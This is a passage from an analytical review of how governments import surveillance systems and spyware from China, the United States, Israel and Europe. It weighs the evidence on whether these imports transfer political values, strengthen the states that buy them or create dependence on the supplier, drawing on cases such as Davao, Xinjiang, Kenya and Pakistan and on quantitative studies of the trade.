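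Ethiopia offers that comparison within one government. It built its network with Chinese loans, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for America's National Security Agency, show that the agency began training Ethiopia's intelligence service to tap online communications in 2002. Ethiopia also bought FinSpy, a program for hacking into computers, from a firm based in Britain and later Germany. Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold it software that hides inside a target's device. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced the use of this software against Ethiopian journalists and opposition figures living abroad. Gagliardone imagines an Ethiopian spy, trained by Americans, using European software to collect data from a Chinese-built network. The Lowy Institute's *Digital authoritarianism not just a China problem* adds that French technology also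 helped Ethiopia's government watch its people. Although the suppliers came from very different political systems, the targets were the Ethiopian government's own critics.

Pegasus, spyware made by Israel's NSO Group, can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments. In 2017 Citizen Lab reported attempts to infect the phones of Mexican journalists and lawyers, and of campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. In 2022 Citizen Lab and its partners reported infections on the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador and at least 30 people in Thailand, many of them in the democracy movement. Such forensic work seldom proves which agency was the customer. Still, people in Mexico had obvious reasons to spy on supporters of a soda tax there, and nothing in Israeli politics would lead anyone to do so. Jili says the Western role in selling products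 such as Pegasus makes American warnings about China look hypocritical to many governments.

In South Africa, the recipient society seems to have shaped the software itself. Private security networks in wealthy neighbourhoods added face recognition and crime prediction software from Australia and Israel. As the systems learned to spot "unusual" behaviour, they flagged black South Africans disproportionately, according to reporting that Gagliardone cites. A later contract with Hikvision expanded these networks but didn't determine how they worked. However, the foreign designers had decided that the software should look for unusual behaviour, and in a segregated suburb that was always likely to mean flagging people who didn't live there.

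### IBM in Davao

Davao, a city in the southern Philippines, bought its system from the American company IBM. The mayor, Sara Duterte, announced the deal, worth just over $3 million, in June 2012. Her father Rodrigo, who later became the country's president, was vice mayor at the time and had been mayor for most of the previous two decades. The city was already watching its streets before the deal. In the Inquirer's *IBM helps transform Davao into 'intelligent' city*, a company representative said that Davao had a working camera centre and that IBM would "put more intelligence into the system".

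The Intercept's *Inside the Video Surveillance Program IBM Built for Philippine Strongman Rodrigo Duterte* (2019) describes how the software IBM added tagged people and cars by features such as size, colour, speed and direction, so officers could search old footage for someone who matched a description. It also helped them monitor crowds and loitering. Accounts differ on whether it collected faces. A 2015 promotional video for the centre shows IBM's face-capture tool being used on pedestrians, but the company says it never supplied face recognition, and the head of the city's emergency centre says the tool never went into regular use.

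In 2009, before the sale, Human Rights Watch reported that death squads in Davao were killing drug dealers, petty criminals and street children, and found evidence in some cases that police or officials were involved. Rodrigo Duterte has always denied any connection with the killings. Police and security officials told The Intercept that the new system had helped their campaign against drugs. One former police commander compared it to "putting more men on the ground". Another official laughed about catching smokers before they had lit their cigarettes. A former army consultant, speaking anonymously, said that police had also used the system to gather intelligence on the political opposition.

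The Intercept did not connect any particular killing to IBM's software. Activists counted 61 death squad killings in 2012, the year of the contract, and at least 213 between 2013 and late 2016, or about 55 a year. If the counts are comparable, the killings continued at about the same rate after the system arrived. This looks like selection, since the violence came first and did not depend on the software. The police accounts of faster searches and easier arrests describe a capability effect. IBM had refined this kind of software on footage from New York police cameras, so any ideas about policing that came with it were presumably American. The idea of watching for loitering may have been one of them, but Davao was already hard on petty offenders.

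### American technology in China's own system

China's surveillance system was itself partly imported. *US Tech Companies Enabled the Surveillance and Detention of Hundreds of Thousands*, Slashdot's summary of a September 2025 Associated Press investigation, reports that American companies designed and built core parts of the system over 25 years and sold Chinese police and government agencies billions of dollars' worth of equipment. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on predictive policing for the "Golden Shield", a national police technology project. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's investigation* reports that IBM's agents also sold its i2 software, which investigators use to find links between people, to police in Xinjiang and to the Ministry of State Security.

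The evidence is unusually good for this subject. It includes leaked emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese firm whose software was central to the mass detentions in Xinjiang, and more than 4,000 Chinese procurement bids, according to The Independent. Other democracies also took part. The first security trade show held by China's police ministry attracted exhibitors from 16 countries, according to the Lowy Institute. Canada's Nortel later sold technology that helped the police intercept phone calls and filter the internet.

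There is no sign that American political values reached the police in Xinjiang along with i2, as some should have if equipment carried its builder's values. The sellers had adapted to the customer, and some of their marketing addressed Chinese police directly. If design carries political purposes, as Winner's argument allows, they may be those of the police force a product was made for, whatever the nationality of its engineers. The cases from Ethiopia, Mexico and Davao can't rule that out, because none of them compares products built for different police forces.

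### Export licences and sales bans

If local rulers set the purposes, a seller's refusal to supply them should slow them down without changing their aims. The limited evidence mostly fits this prediction. Israel's Defence Ministry has to license exports of Pegasus, so the sales had official approval. In November 2021 the United States put NSO, the maker of Pegasus, on a trade blacklist because governments had used its spyware against journalists and activists. The listing restricted what NSO could buy from American companies but did not forbid it to sell. Citizen Lab later found new infections from 2022 at a Mexican human rights organisation.

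Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. In 2017 Citizen Lab reported that Ethiopian dissidents abroad were being sent spyware made by the Israeli company Cyberbit. The targeting of dissidents continued despite the change of supplier, which may have had nothing to do with Italy's decision. Pakistan likewise kept filtering its internet when Geedge's technology replaced Sandvine's.

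Companies themselves have also withdrawn products. In 2020 IBM announced it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. It says it divested the i2 products in December 2021, but divesting a product line does not take it away from police who already use it.

Demand for a surveillance system in Davao continued after IBM, an American supplier, left. IBM says it has supplied nothing to the city's command centre since 2012, and has not said that human rights were the reason. The Intercept points out that IBM, in its own filings, treated the project as continuing after that date, and a city security official estimated that the system fell out of use in late 2016. By then Rodrigo Duterte was president and had extended his war on drugs to the whole country. In 2018 his government was reported to have secured a loan of 20 billion pesos to work with a Chinese firm on installing thousands of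 cameras in Davao and Manila, along with software to recognise faces and vehicles.

These cases are a biased sample, because researchers find the spyware and cameras that governments managed to buy. If a refused export licence left a police force without spyware, there would be no infected phone to examine, so researchers may miss the successes of export control. A fair test would follow governments whose orders were refused and record how long they took to find another seller and whom they arrested in the meantime. So far, the evidence shows that determined buyers can often replace a supplier, but not that refusing them is useless, since a two-year delay can matter a great deal to the people they would have watched.

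### Whose agency?

"African agency" can mean a president's freedom to buy what he wants, which may leave citizens with less freedom. Gagliardone raised this problem in 2014 by asking whose agency China was supporting. Western donors usually chose a cause, such as a free press, and then looked for local partners, while China started with the government. It gave Zimbabwe's state broadcaster a van for outside broadcasts and helped Liberia's with satellite transmission, while private media and campaign groups received little. Even a lender that does everything its local partner asks can shift power towards the state if that partner is always the government.

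That effect is not neutral, even though it is not value transfer. In a democracy, it strengthens an institution that the constitution may be meant to restrain. Jili similarly criticizes procurement in a paper for the Atlantic Council, arguing that governments acquire these systems on reasonable grounds but without public consent or strong rules on their use. The governments of Kenya and Uganda disclose little about their purchases, although their own laws call for transparency.

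Jili wants researchers to take African choices seriously, but warns that accounts that leave out the obstacles to those choices "only romanticize African volition". A city that needs cameras and has only one affordable offer, tied to a loan, still makes a choice, but not a very free one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay similarly insists on Africa's active role, but warns that the continent may become a passive consumer of other people's technology.

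The view is also convenient for sellers. When critics raised the misuse of cameras in Kenya, a Huawei executive there replied that the company installs and maintains the technology at the request of the police, who are responsible for how they use it. IBM similarly told the Associated Press that any abuse of its older systems in China was "entirely outside of IBM's control". Jili calls Huawei's argument reductive, if not misleading, because it assumes that only one party can be responsible. A company that knows a police force's record and still sells it the means to find its targets can share the blame, even if the police choose those targets themselves.

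Citizens and legislators sometimes get a say. Greitens describes how people in Malta objected to face recognition in a Huawei project, and the project's director then said that the company would neither operate the equipment nor have direct access to it. Philippine legislators raised concerns about the Huawei camera deal, and the interior secretary answered that Filipinos would handle all the data. Both assurances were about keeping the data from China, and neither limited what local police could do with the cameras.

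## The view that imports strengthen existing institutions and create dependence

Neither Malta's project director nor the Philippine interior secretary explained who would restrain the local police once they had the cameras. Another group of scholars focuses on that problem. They agree that imported equipment rarely converts anyone to the builder's politics, but they do not think it is neutral. They argue that it strengthens the state against its citizens where nothing restrains the state, and that it can leave the state dependent on the supplier's money and engineers.

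### The same equipment under different institutions

Huawei's equipment is dual-use, since a network that brings people online also lets a government monitor them or cut them off. Carter and Carter start from this fact in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) and argue that autocracies and democracies want such equipment for different reasons and face different limits once they have it.

The aims differ because rulers fear different ways of losing power. By Carter and Carter's count, coups and assassinations accounted for 70 percent of autocrats' exits from power in an average year between 1960 and 1989. From 1990 to 2021 the figure was 25 percent, while elections, term limits, revolts and other popular pressure accounted for 68 percent. An autocrat now has good reason to buy tools that identify protest leaders or stop crowds from organising. An elected president needs votes, and cheap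 internet access may win some. Indonesia received $391 million from Huawei, more than any other country in their data, and Carter and Carter link part of this to President Joko Widodo's plans for the technology industry. They add that his predecessor may have been more interested in public security, so the motives were mixed even in their leading example.

The limits come from courts, legislatures and independent media, and from citizens who organise when those institutions weaken. In Costa Rica, another large Huawei customer, prosecutors raided the president's offices over a unit that had gathered confidential personal data. A privacy law limits a president only if someone can enforce it against him. Uganda's 1995 constitution protects privacy, but Carter and Carter write that the government ignored laws that forbade it to spy on opposition leaders. They add that it passed new laws in 2010,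 2011 and 2022 that gave it more freedom to monitor communications and punish online speech.

Leaders' aims and the limits on their power usually go together, so it is hard to tell which matters more to how a government uses surveillance equipment. If democracies use it with restraint because their leaders want votes, a leader who decides that spying wins elections is dangerous immediately. If courts prevent abuse, the danger comes when that leader takes control of them, perhaps years after the cameras were installed.

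Weak democracies would be the place to test this, but a simple division into autocracies and democracies hides them. Steven Feldstein, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told the United States Institute of Peace that authoritarian states are far more likely to practise digital repression, but that India, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines do it too. Democracies tend to prefer disinformation to mass surveillance or heavy filtering. Feldstein regards the Chinese cameras in Manila as a side activity. Rodrigo Duterte's government relied mainly on propaganda and the harassment of critics, chiefly through Facebook, an American platform, so a study that counted only cameras would miss most of its digital repression.

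### Tools that governments could not use

A government also needs the capacity to use the tools it buys. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), Feldstein's book *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021) includes fieldwork in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia, and lists state capacity among the factors that shape a government's digital strategy. In the USIP interview, Feldstein says that digital tools can transform repression in countries such as China and Russia, which already have capable security agencies. The effect is smaller in Bangladesh or Uganda, which lack disciplined forces, a clear chain of command and people trained to interpret the data. Carter and Carter, citing the book, say that several governments imported such tools and then struggled to use them.

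When software matches a face, someone has to check the match, decide whether it matters and send officers before the person leaves. Shutting down the internet can take little more than an order to the network operators. Carter and Carter suggest that shutdowns may therefore be technically easier than surveillance, though they also deprive the government of messages it might have read.

Low capacity makes the argument about institutions hard to test. If a country buys cameras and repression does not rise, its courts may have restrained the police, or the police may not have known how to run the system. In the second case, repression would rise once trained staff arrived. Feldstein's evidence is also limited because all three of his case studies come from volatile political settings. Rød, who reviewed the book, wondered what the same tools do in stable autocracies and mature democracies.

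Suppliers can make up for what a government lacks. Carter and Carter think weak capacity may be why Huawei offers its customers staff as well as equipment. They cite reports that its engineers shared an office with Ugandan police and helped them intercept the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition leader. If those reports are right, the police gained an ability they could not use on their own.

### Leased sovereignty

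Jili, whose fieldwork in Nairobi also informs the case for African agency, has emphasized this kind of reliance the most. In *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, Jili argues that Chinese-backed projects combine finance, vendors, installation, training, maintenance and political partnership in one offer. This lets a state conveniently expand what it can do, but it narrows the procedures by which the government chooses and oversees the system.

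A ministry that bought a surveillance system through separate contracts could compare bids for the cameras, hire another company to maintain them and cancel the second phase if the first disappointed. Accepting a loan for the whole package settles most of those decisions at once. Jili reports in *The Spread of Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa* that the Export-Import Bank lent Kenya $71 million to extend its fibre network to 36 districts, on condition that Huawei do the work. Jili also says that hurried loan arrangements for Nairobi's safe city system weakened competition.

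Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, describes African governments' purchases of foreign surveillance systems as a leasing of sovereignty. Leaders buy the systems to strengthen the state, but when they hand police functions to a company such as Huawei, the government partly becomes a "holding company" that franchises out its own work. The state gains power over its citizens but loses some control over how it uses that power.

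The published evidence does not fully support the metaphor. Hiring a contractor to run a command centre does not let the contractor decide whom to arrest, and Jili presents deepening dependence as a hypothesis. To confirm it, a researcher would need the contracts, the cost of ending them and a list of tasks that Kenyan police cannot do without Huawei's staff. Jili's 14 months of fieldwork for *The Coded Gaze* consisted of interviews, policy analysis and observation inside institutions. These methods are better suited to learning how officials think about the technology than to estimating what it would cost to end the contracts.

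Recipients can also become dependent without a contract that binds them. Huawei credited its equipment with a 46 percent fall in crime between 2014 and 2015 in the parts of Kenya it covered. Police reports show a smaller fall in Nairobi, and reported crime rose there and in Mombasa in 2017 and 2018. According to Jili, people rarely conclude from such failures that the technology doesn't work, and instead treat them as a reason to buy more of it. The purchases therefore change how officials think about policing, or at least reinforce a habit, but the belief that the next upgrade will fix the problem is not especially Chinese.

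Ethiopia shows that a large debt to China does not have to shut out other suppliers. In 2011 it ended ZTE's monopoly on its telecom contracts, partly because ZTE had done a poor job, and brought in Huawei, though the money still came from China. A decade later it sold an $850 million operating licence to a group backed by American development finance that included Kenya's Safaricom, Britain's Vodafone and Japan's Sumitomo. China's Silk Road Fund backed the losing bid. However, Ethiopia did not try to replace the network that its state operator already runs, which would have been much harder than licensing a competitor.

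### Whether dependence can become value transfer

Dependence might still change a country's norms if it lasts long enough. DFRLab's 2026 paper on the Digital Silk Road describes how this could start. Chinese companies sell networks, data centres, software and technical standards that fit together, so a customer who has one part finds it cheaper to buy the next from the same source. Each purchase raises the cost of switching suppliers. Police then write their procedures around the software, and lawmakers may later take those procedures for granted when they write a law. The country would end up with rules that nobody had debated and that resembled the builder's.

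The figures cited as evidence of dependence don't measure it. China Observers' *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics?* reports that China supplied 51 percent of Africa's surveillance technology imports in 2023, compared with 22 percent from the European Union. Market share shows where countries buy, but little about how hard it would be for them to switch suppliers. DFRLab counts 108 standards agreements between China and 65 foreign and international bodies. In one passage of its paper, DFRLab says these agreements tie infrastructure loans to Chinese standards. In another, it describes them as cooperation agreements between standards organisations, which would bind a borrower much less.

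Most technical standards also have no political content. China's long-term plan with Pakistan for 2017 to 2030 promotes a Chinese standard for digital television, according to ISDP's *From Corridors to Code*. That standard could outlast several Pakistani governments, because replacing it would mean replacing transmitters and receivers. It determines which televisions can pick up a signal, but a station can use it to broadcast opposition speeches as easily as official ones.

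A setting that governs how police work, such as how long the system keeps footage or whether an officer must record a reason for a search, would more plausibly carry the builder's values. Suppose the builder set the software to keep all footage for a year, and the government that bought it loses an election. If the new government wants to delete footage after a month but can't afford the supplier's fee, it depends on the supplier. If the change is free and the new government defends the one-year rule in parliament as ordinary good policing, it has probably adopted the builder's norm. Someone would still have to check that the previous government hadn't requested the one-year rule itself.

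No published case passes this test. Pakistan, where fieldwork is unusually detailed, comes closest. In *The Beijing Effect*, Erie and Streinz (2021) argue that governments imitate China's approach because they want "data sovereignty", meaning state control over data, while Chinese companies supply the infrastructure. They reject the idea that China exports a complete system of government. They consider this sovereignty largely an illusion, since a government that relies on a foreign company to build and run its network does not fully control the data on it. In Pakistan, where they interviewed people between 2017 and 2020, they found "congruence" between the Chinese and Pakistani states, which both put security before privacy. Pakistan's own laws and fear of terrorism had already produced much of this similarity, and dependence on Chinese equipment made it easier to act on.

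Their account of Lahore's cameras illustrates this. Huawei installed about 10,000 for the provincial police, and Pakistan's military and intelligence services later began using the network too. The equipment helped some of the country's most powerful institutions gain more power, and no one in China needed to suggest it. Pakistani institutions could also resist such purchases. In 2012 activists persuaded five leading technology companies not to supply a national web filter. The campaign changed what Pakistan bought, but the government still wanted a filter and eventually obtained a modified system from a Canadian company.

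Dependence may also affect what governments say abroad. DFRLab reports that Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam, Serbia and Cuba often support China's positions on AI at the United Nations, and attributes this to pragmatism and reliance on Chinese infrastructure more than ideology. Cuba and Vietnam are weak evidence that dependence has this effect, because one-party states have their own reasons to favour state control. Comparing each country's votes before and after its main Chinese contracts would show whether its position changed.

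### What evidence could settle

Scholars who stress institutions and dependence partly agree with both of the other camps. They expect governments to pursue their own aims, as do those who say that local rulers decide, and they expect the choice of supplier to have lasting effects, as do those who say that China's model spreads. The three camps make different predictions on three matters of fact.

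| | China's model travels | Local rulers decide | Institutions and dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys | Governments that admire China's way of ruling or that Beijing courts | Governments with a local purpose, from fighting crime to watching opponents | Governments of all kinds, especially those short of money or skilled staff |
| What changes afterwards | New targets, offences and rules that resemble China's | More of what the government already did, whoever the supplier is | More repression where courts and media are weak, and repeat contracts for the supplier |
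| What happens when governments change | Officials keep the imported norms under leaders who did not choose them | The uses follow the new rulers' aims | The uses change as far as institutions allow, but the debts, supplier and standards remain |

Carter and Carter found that Huawei's projects went more often to populous countries, poorer ones and those already receiving Chinese aid. After they controlled for such factors, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get the projects. This is somewhat at odds with their own theory, which gives autocrats a stronger motive to buy and so implies that they should buy more. They could reply that every government wants a cheap phone network, and communications made up about 90 percent of the projects' value. That reply is less convincing for face recognition, which has fewer uses outside security.

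To establish what changes after a purchase, researchers need to compare countries that bought similar equipment but have different courts, and countries with similar courts that bought from different suppliers. A simple count of known abuses could make the better-protected country look worse, because its free press exposes spying that an autocracy would hide. Carter and Carter estimate that digital repression rises after Huawei projects in autocracies but not in democracies, which fits the view that imports strengthen existing institutions.

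A change of government can support both accounts in the same country. Suppose a new president stops the surveillance of opponents but renews the maintenance contract because nobody else can service the cameras. The president's aims explain the first decision, and dependence on the supplier explains the second.

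## Which governments buy surveillance AI, and when

The three camps disagree about who buys surveillance systems. This is the easiest of their disagreements to check, because sales leave more public traces than motives do. The fullest record of sales is in the Brookings paper that warned this trade could create autocracies. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman wrote it and revised it in April 2025. In May 2026, Kao's website still listed that version as a working paper, which the *American Economic Review* had invited the team to resubmit.

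The record also gives the year of each deal, which helps test for selection by showing whether governments were already increasing political control when they bought the systems.

### Collecting the deals

Customs statistics have no code for AI, so Beraja and colleagues collected deals from public announcements, mostly by the companies involved. They began with the 1,300 entries in the bibliography of a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance. They used software to extract the exporter, importer, year and company from each source, and a research assistant checked the results. Only 313 of the entries described a deal. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in the report, which produced 15,351 documents, and did the same for other surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. To check how much the software missed, they read the 206 documents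 about Google that it had rejected and found two deals.

The final record has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals.

Beraja and colleagues describe their subject as trade in face recognition, but their examples are broader. They include German security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao, and an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. The researchers also count sales to private companies because, they say, many of these are subcontracts for a government. They repeat most of their tests on a narrower set of "smart city" deals, where the government is clearly the buyer.

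A raw count of Chinese sales would reveal little about politics, because China sells a great deal of everything to most countries. A ministry that buys Chinese cameras may also buy Chinese drones, for the same reasons of price or distance. Beraja and colleagues therefore took United Nations trade figures for 16 product categories linked to other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics, and looked for ways in which AI departs from the usual pattern. To find out whether China's AI exports lean towards less democratic countries, they in effect calculated:

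tilt = (AI to less democratic countries − AI to mature democracies) − (other technologies to less democratic countries − other technologies to mature democracies)

Each term is the share of countries that buy from China at all, because a count of press releases cannot be compared with a customs value in dollars. Mature democracies are countries that score at least 7 on Polity, an index that runs from −10 to 10, and all others count as autocracies or weak democracies. If China sold AI to 60 percent of autocracies and weak democracies and 40 percent of mature democracies, and sold robots to 95 percent of both groups, the tilt would be 20 percentage points.

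### China's advantage

Beraja and colleagues found that, after controlling for distance and the size of both economies, China was about as likely as other exporters to sell most frontier technologies to a given country. Its lead over the others was 47 percentage points wider in surveillance AI. The United States had the second-largest advantage, more than ten points smaller than China's.

They attribute part of this lead to demand from the Chinese state. In earlier research, the same economists found that unrest in a Chinese locality led its police to buy more face recognition. The contracts gave companies access to government data, such as video from street cameras, to train their software on, and the companies that won them became more likely to export. Foreign governments are therefore buying from an industry that grew partly by helping Chinese police contain protest. This history gives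 the argument from design some factual support, but nobody in this research compared the products' settings with those of a rival.

### Less democratic buyers

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, autocracies and weak democracies "are more likely to import surveillance AI". This is true only relative to their other purchases. The chance that such a country imports a given frontier product from a given exporter is 3.8 percentage points lower than for a mature democracy with an economy of the same size. For AI, this gap is 3.3 points smaller, so the two groups are about equally likely to buy it. Mature democracies have made many more deals overall, although China has made more deals per country with autocracies and weak democracies.

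| Average surveillance AI deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

In the main estimate, China's tilt is 22.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 10.3, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 42 points. The American tilt is −1.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Beraja and colleagues put both exporters into one model, they found a difference of 32 points between them, with a standard error of 10. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese and American companies have different customers.

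The reason is less clear. American companies might be avoiding autocracies, but only three of the 23 in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have announced a ban that would limit such sales, the earliest in 2018. Before that year, American exports leaned clearly towards mature democracies, by 23 points. That lean disappears over the whole period, so later American sales must have gone more often to less democratic countries, despite the bans. China's tilt in the earlier years was 0.166, but that figure needs checking because identical Chinese results appear in an appendix table for a different sample.

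Chinese aid does not explain the tilt either. Countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy Chinese AI, and controlling for aid barely changed the estimate. This weakens the idea that Beijing uses surveillance exports to reward its clients, though Beraja and colleagues note that they cannot observe hidden subsidies. They also found that less democratic countries that invested little in AI bought more from China, which looks like ordinary demand for something a country cannot make at home.

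### Purchases in years of unrest

The best evidence about motives comes from the timing of purchases. Beraja and colleagues compared each country with itself from year to year, after removing changes common to all countries. This accounts for the fact that some countries are always more restless and repressive than others. They measured unrest with a database of political events drawn from news reports around the world, which contained about 18.4 million relevant events.

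In autocracies and weak democracies, the chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal was 7.3 to 9.7 percentage points higher in years with one standard deviation more unrest, depending on the controls used. For smart city deals, the chance was 4.0 to 5.6 points higher. Mature democracies showed no such increase, and unrest did not lead less democratic governments to buy more of China's other frontier technology.

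Imports had not been climbing before the unrest, and Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that unrest caused the purchases. The check is weak because it only compares imports two years before the unrest with imports one year before, which can't reveal much of a trend. The main estimates are also only about twice their standard errors, and the lowest is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

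The measure of unrest includes threats, investigations and coercion as well as protests and riots. One of the sample headlines reports that police in Laos arrested eight activists who were planning a protest. A year of high "unrest" may therefore be a year in which the government cracked down. This hardly matters for the problem of selection, since in both cases the government was already in conflict with its citizens when it made the deal. New equipment is unlikely to have caused that conflict because, as Carter and Carter point out, Huawei's projects generally take several years to carry out.

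Beraja and colleagues also argue that governments facing unrest want Chinese AI in particular, citing the lack of a significant increase in imports from the United States. But the American estimates, at 0.110 to 0.236, are larger than the Chinese ones. With standard errors of about 0.14, they are too imprecise to show whether unrest affects American sales less than Chinese sales, equally or more.

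Purchases of Chinese weapons also rose in years of unrest, but Chinese investment in construction and infrastructure did not. This fits better with rulers wanting more means of coercion, and buying cameras and guns together, than with Beijing paying more attention to troubled countries. Greater attention from Beijing should have increased investment as well.

### Elections and regime change

The findings about these countries' later politics are the easiest part of the research to misread. Beraja and colleagues used an index of election quality, built from questions such as whether the opposition could run, whether the media favoured the incumbent and whether foreign monitors could attend. For 46 autocracies and weak democracies, they tested whether the change in the index between the mid-2000s and around 2019 was related to how much Chinese surveillance AI each country had imported in years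 of high unrest.

The index fell more in countries that imported more. An increase of one standard deviation in such imports was associated with a drop of 0.556 in the index, with a standard error of 0.209. That drop is large, since the index's standard deviation among these countries is about 0.6. For American surveillance AI, the corresponding drop was 0.671, but with a larger standard error of 0.360.

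Beraja and colleagues write that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control". They do not claim that the cameras damaged the elections. The American result supports this reading. If Chinese technology had brought Chinese politics with it, American technology should have been accompanied by a smaller decline or none. There is no sign of that, although the American estimate is too imprecise to establish that the two declines are equal.

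The index's component for peaceful elections fell most, by 0.774, and its component for monitoring fell by 0.473. The component for fair elections, which covers barred candidates and harassment of the opposition, did not clearly change. The peacefulness component partly measures whether riots followed the vote, so part of the measured decline may be more unrest. Controlling for a country's total unrest made little difference to the overall result. But when the team looked only at smart city deals, where the government was certainly the customer, the decline shrank to 0.206 with a standard error of 0.240, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

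A separate test followed the same kinds of countries year by year. Chinese AI imports in a year of average unrest had no clear relation to the quality of later elections. Only imports that coincided with high unrest preceded a decline. This is again what we would expect if the ruler's response to unrest drove both the imports and the decline.

Beraja and colleagues also divided autocracies and weak democracies by how much Chinese AI they had imported in times of high unrest, and compared how many became consolidated democracies. One of the 21 heavy importers did (about 5 percent), as did five of the 23 light importers (22 percent). The gap rests on six transitions among 44 countries. By our own calculation, using Fisher's exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 19 percent of the time if imports and transitions were unrelated. Moving one transition from the light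 importers to the heavy ones would change the rates to 10 percent for heavy importers and 17 percent for light ones.

Even a real gap would not show that surveillance prevented democracy, because a government that intends to stay in power has more reason to order cameras than one that gives in to protesters. Beraja and colleagues stress that their sample is small, and suggest that a set of tactics, including weapons purchases and rigged institutions, may have entrenched these governments.

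### What companies leave out of their announcements

All these results depend on what companies choose to make public. The record contains 250 Chinese deals, while Huawei alone has reported safe city systems in more than 700 cities. One contract can cover several cities, but the record must still be missing many sales. Beraja and colleagues found a price for only about one deal in twenty. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest.

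Missing deals would bias the data little if companies left them out at random, but American firms have an obvious reason to keep quiet about sales to autocracies. The team found that at least some announce them anyway, as one did with a deal in Kuwait. When the team dropped American exports from the data, China's advantage over the remaining exporters was slightly larger than before. The finding that China leads the market therefore holds without the American deals, but this test can't check the comparison between China's tilt and America's, which requires them.

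Chinese companies may be selective in the opposite direction when they publicise contracts. In a democracy, news of a contract can bring protests and questions in parliament, as Huawei's project did in Malta, so a supplier may prefer to keep the contract quiet. A company that announced its sales in autocracies but not those in democracies would appear to favour autocracies even if it sold equally to both. Secrecy is common. Carter and Carter report that Huawei's safe city contract in Mauritius required the police and the national telecom company to plead confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it.

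Purchases are also hard to date from announcements. A city may have negotiated for a camera system for two years before riots prompted the government to sign, or to publicise a deal it had already made. In the second case, unrest would affect what governments want to publicise rather than what they buy.

### Huawei's other customers

Carter and Carter found that regime type did not predict which countries received Huawei projects, which seems to conflict with the finding that China's AI sales lean towards less democratic countries. They used a database of Chinese development finance that lists 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. They tested which features of a country predicted the value of its projects in a given year.

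By value, 55 percent of these projects went to democracies, but without Indonesia almost 70 percent went to autocracies. This lean towards autocracies disappeared once Carter and Carter controlled for population, income and Chinese aid. Natural resources and recent coup attempts also made no difference to where Huawei's projects went, whereas unrest does seem to lead governments to buy surveillance AI.

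Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team counted. The Huawei money went mainly to communications equipment, which governments of every kind want. The median project was worth $1.2 million, a small fraction of what surveillance AI contracts with known prices typically cost. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, published by Britain's Institute of Development Studies, describes the same confusion across the field, with some researchers treating any digital infrastructure as surveillance technology and others counting only smart city projects. Carter and Carter themselves note that Chinese exports of face recognition, by contrast, do flow disproportionately to non-democracies with a history of unrest.

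The two teams also drew their samples and categories differently. The Huawei data include only projects recorded as Chinese development finance, which may partly explain why Chinese aid predicts those projects. Carter and Carter also divide democracies from autocracies at a fairly low cut-off, 0.42 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy. A country with flawed elections can therefore count as a democracy in their study while Beraja and colleagues group it with the autocracies.

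These differences don't fully settle the question, because Greitens, who counted only Chinese policing platforms, also found that a country's level of democracy mattered little and that crime mattered more. Some other national characteristic may explain the apparent effect of regime type. Beraja and colleagues tested 167 other characteristics one at a time, and several predicted purchases of Chinese AI about as well as regime type did. The figure for countries with above-median populations was 0.215, almost the same as the 0.222 for autocracies and weak democracies, and it was slightly higher for countries with large labour forces. Countries with higher incomes per person bought less. Beraja and colleagues' main model adjusts for the total size of an economy, but not for population or income per person, both of which Carter and Carter found to matter.

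China may therefore appear to prefer less democratic customers partly because large, poor countries want cheap equipment. This objection applies less to the link between unrest and purchases. That link comes from comparing each country with itself over time, and a country's population and average income change little between a quiet year and a turbulent one.

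## Whether digital repression rises after the equipment arrives

A government that buys surveillance equipment in a year of unrest may use it to arrest its critics, or may never get it working, and sales records don't show which happened. In 2020 Greitens wrote that nobody yet knew whether the technology was eroding democratic institutions in the countries that adopted it. Carter and Carter made the most thorough attempt to find out in a 2025 article. They compared digital repression before and after Huawei's projects around the world, and concluded that the projects increased it in autocracies and had no clear effect in democracies. The evidence for the increase in autocracies is fairly good, and much stronger than the evidence that democracies are unaffected.

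### What the study counts

This analysis covers the same 153 projects as the findings on Huawei's customers, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. To measure repression, Carter and Carter used V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate each country's politics year by year. They chose four of its questions about the internet: how often the government blocks political content, how often it shuts down access, how thoroughly it monitors political posts on social media, and how likely it is to arrest someone for posting against it. They reversed the scales so that a higher score means more repression.

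None of the four questions concerns street cameras or face recognition. Most of the money went on communications equipment, so the study is more about phone and internet networks than surveillance AI. These networks can plausibly lead to censorship. The ones Huawei installs generally contain devices for deep packet inspection. Carter and Carter cite researchers who found these devices in 72 countries, at least 18 of which had used them to censor the internet.

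Carter and Carter count a country as a recipient from the year Huawei commits a minimum sum, and in every later year because the equipment stays. They repeated the analysis with five minimums, from $250,000 to $10 million. Forty countries received at least $250,000, 34 at least $1 million and 19 at least $10 million. The study analyses autocracies and democracies separately, so each estimate uses fewer countries than these totals.

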